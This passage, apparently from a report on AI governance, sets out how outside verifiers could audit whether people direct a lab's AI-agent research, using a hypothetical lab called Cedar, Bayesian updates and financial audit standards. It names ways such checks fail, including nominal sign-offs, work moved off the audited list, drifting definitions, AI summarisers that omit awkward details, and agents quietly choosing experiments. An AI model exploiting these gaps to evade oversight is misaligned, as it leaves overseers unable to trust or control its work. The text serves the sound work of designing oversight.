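Cedar's records are one shared weakness, but a lab could also pass checks that use separate sources, perhaps without anyone intending to deceive the verifier. This could happen in at least four ways.

Approval can be nominal. A manager might stop reading agents' memos because the last 50 were right, or because her boss only wants a signature to show the auditors. Outsiders can look for whether the time she spends depends on what is at stake. If she spends four minutes on a routine experiment and four minutes on a $50 million training run, she probably isn't judging either.

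Work can also move outside the sample. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it "portfolio blindness" when an audit covers a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses riskier ones. A team might innocently switch to a new internal platform that isn't on the auditors' list, while a dishonest lab might send its agents' experiments to a contractor. Auditors who start from the lab's list of experiments can't discover what is missing from it, so they should also work backwards from the finished model. If the model was trained with a technique that no listed experiment tested, the lab probably tested it somewhere else.

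Definitions can drift too. "Chosen by a person" might once have meant that a researcher wrote the plan, and later come to include picking an option from an agent's shortlist. A lab might stretch the phrase deliberately, or its staff might get used to working that way. To detect this, the verifier can keep 50 old cases, have the lab classify them again every quarter, and check whether the answers change. A fixed definition can also become outdated. If a lab counts only runs above a million GPU-hours as large, greater efficiency will let agents do more of the important work below that limit. A sign of this would be smaller runs accounting for a growing share of the improvements in the lab's models.

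Finally, the auditors may have far too many transcripts to read and so rely on AI summaries. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had this problem and handed much of their analysis to AI agents. A dishonest lab could also supply a summarising tool that leaves out awkward details. Bodkin and colleagues want the board that oversees the auditors to watch for overreliance on AI. One sign is an auditor who can't point to the original message behind a finding. People should also read a random sample of the original transcripts and compare them with the summaries.

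A lab's usual metrics might not change in any of these cases. Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable metrics are not evidence that staff understand the work.

### When the checks disagree

If Cedar had passed three independent checks and failed a fourth, the verifier's belief would have been 54%, lower than the 70% she started with. A fail counts for more than a pass because labs without human direction fail a check 40% of the time, eight times as often as labs with it. It would take five passes to make up for one fail.

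The verifier shouldn't stop at 54%, though. The PCAOB requires auditors who find conflicting evidence to do the further work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. She should first ask whether the two checks covered the same work and period. At Cedar, a difference in dates explained the former researcher's account.

If the conflict remains, the verifier should give more weight to the more reliable evidence. The PCAOB generally considers original documents more reliable than copies, and evidence auditors obtain directly more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. It also says that questioning staff is not enough by itself to show that a control works. Suppose a manager says that a run was her idea, but the original log shows an agent suggesting it two days before any person mentioned it. The verifier should rely on the log unless the manager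 can produce something earlier. If Cedar's record also credited her with the idea, the verifier should stop trusting the other 23 records, because the same agent wrote them.

### When the lab refuses access

If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count the refusal against it and that there be a fair way to settle disputes. How much the refusal should count depends on how likely labs with and without human direction are to refuse. Suppose Cedar had withheld its original logs, and the verifier thought that 20% of labs with human direction would do the same, compared with 50% of labs without it. Her estimate of the probability that humans direct Cedar's research would have fallen from 79% to 60%. But if a court order prevented Cedar from sharing the logs, either kind of lab would have had to refuse, so the refusal should not have changed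 her estimate.

The verifier should offer an alternative before she counts a refusal against the lab. She could read the logs on Cedar's premises, or both sides could agree on a lawyer to read them and answer a fixed set of questions.

If Cedar still refused, she would have to decide what to publish. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion if the client has significantly limited the audit, and should explain why. The same rule makes sense here. A belief of 60% doesn't establish that agents direct Cedar's research, but a lab shouldn't get a favourable verdict after blocking the check that mattered most. Comprehension audits would be stricter, because a missed examination would pause the work.

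### A verdict with an expiry date

The four types of opinion that financial auditors give would also suit a claim about human direction.

| Opinion | In a financial audit | For human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The evidence supports the claim for all the work it covers |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The evidence supports the claim except, for example, in one team where agents chose the experiments |
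| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | The evidence shows that people were not directing the research |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The lab withheld too much, or its records were too poor |

A qualified opinion has to be specific. The PCAOB rejects phrases such as "subject to" as too weak, and says an exception should describe the possible effect on the accounts, not merely the limit on the auditor's work. A verifier who couldn't see the logs for three of Cedar's runs should write that agents may have chosen as many as three of the 24, not just that she couldn't examine three runs.

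Small doubts can also add up. IAASB's *ISA 705 Revised* requires auditors, in extremely rare cases, to decline to give an opinion even when they have enough evidence about each uncertainty, because the uncertainties may interact. Such cases may be less rare in research. It might be acceptable for managers to choose only from agents' shortlists, or to understand the options mainly through agents' summaries, but doing both could leave them with very little control.

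Before reaching a verdict, the verifier should review all the evidence again, including anything that contradicts her conclusion. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revised standards on audit evidence, which are open for comment until 15 December 2026. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, says the revised standards would add a "stand-back" step, in which auditors evaluate whether their tests have produced enough good evidence.

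She should also judge the lab's evidence separately from its conclusion, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

The expiry date should depend on how quickly the facts could change. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems continuously. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that human direction at Cedar lapses without outsiders noticing, and that once lost it doesn't return. The verifier's 85% would fall to 73% after three months and to just under 70%, where she started, after four. Three months is therefore a reasonable limit. It should be counted from the end of the period she examined rather than from publication, because a verdict that took three months to publish would already be out of date.

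Her verdict on Cedar might read:

> We are 85% confident that people directed Cedar's research from July to September. We started at 70% and counted four of our five checks as one because they relied on the same AI-written records. We could not have detected experiments missing from the computing log, or managers who had agreed on a false account. This verdict expires on 31 December, or earlier if Cedar lets agents start large runs without approval.

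She publishes her starting point and explains how she counted the checks, so readers who disagree with either can redo the calculation. Someone who began only 40% sure that people direct Cedar's research would end up 63% sure.
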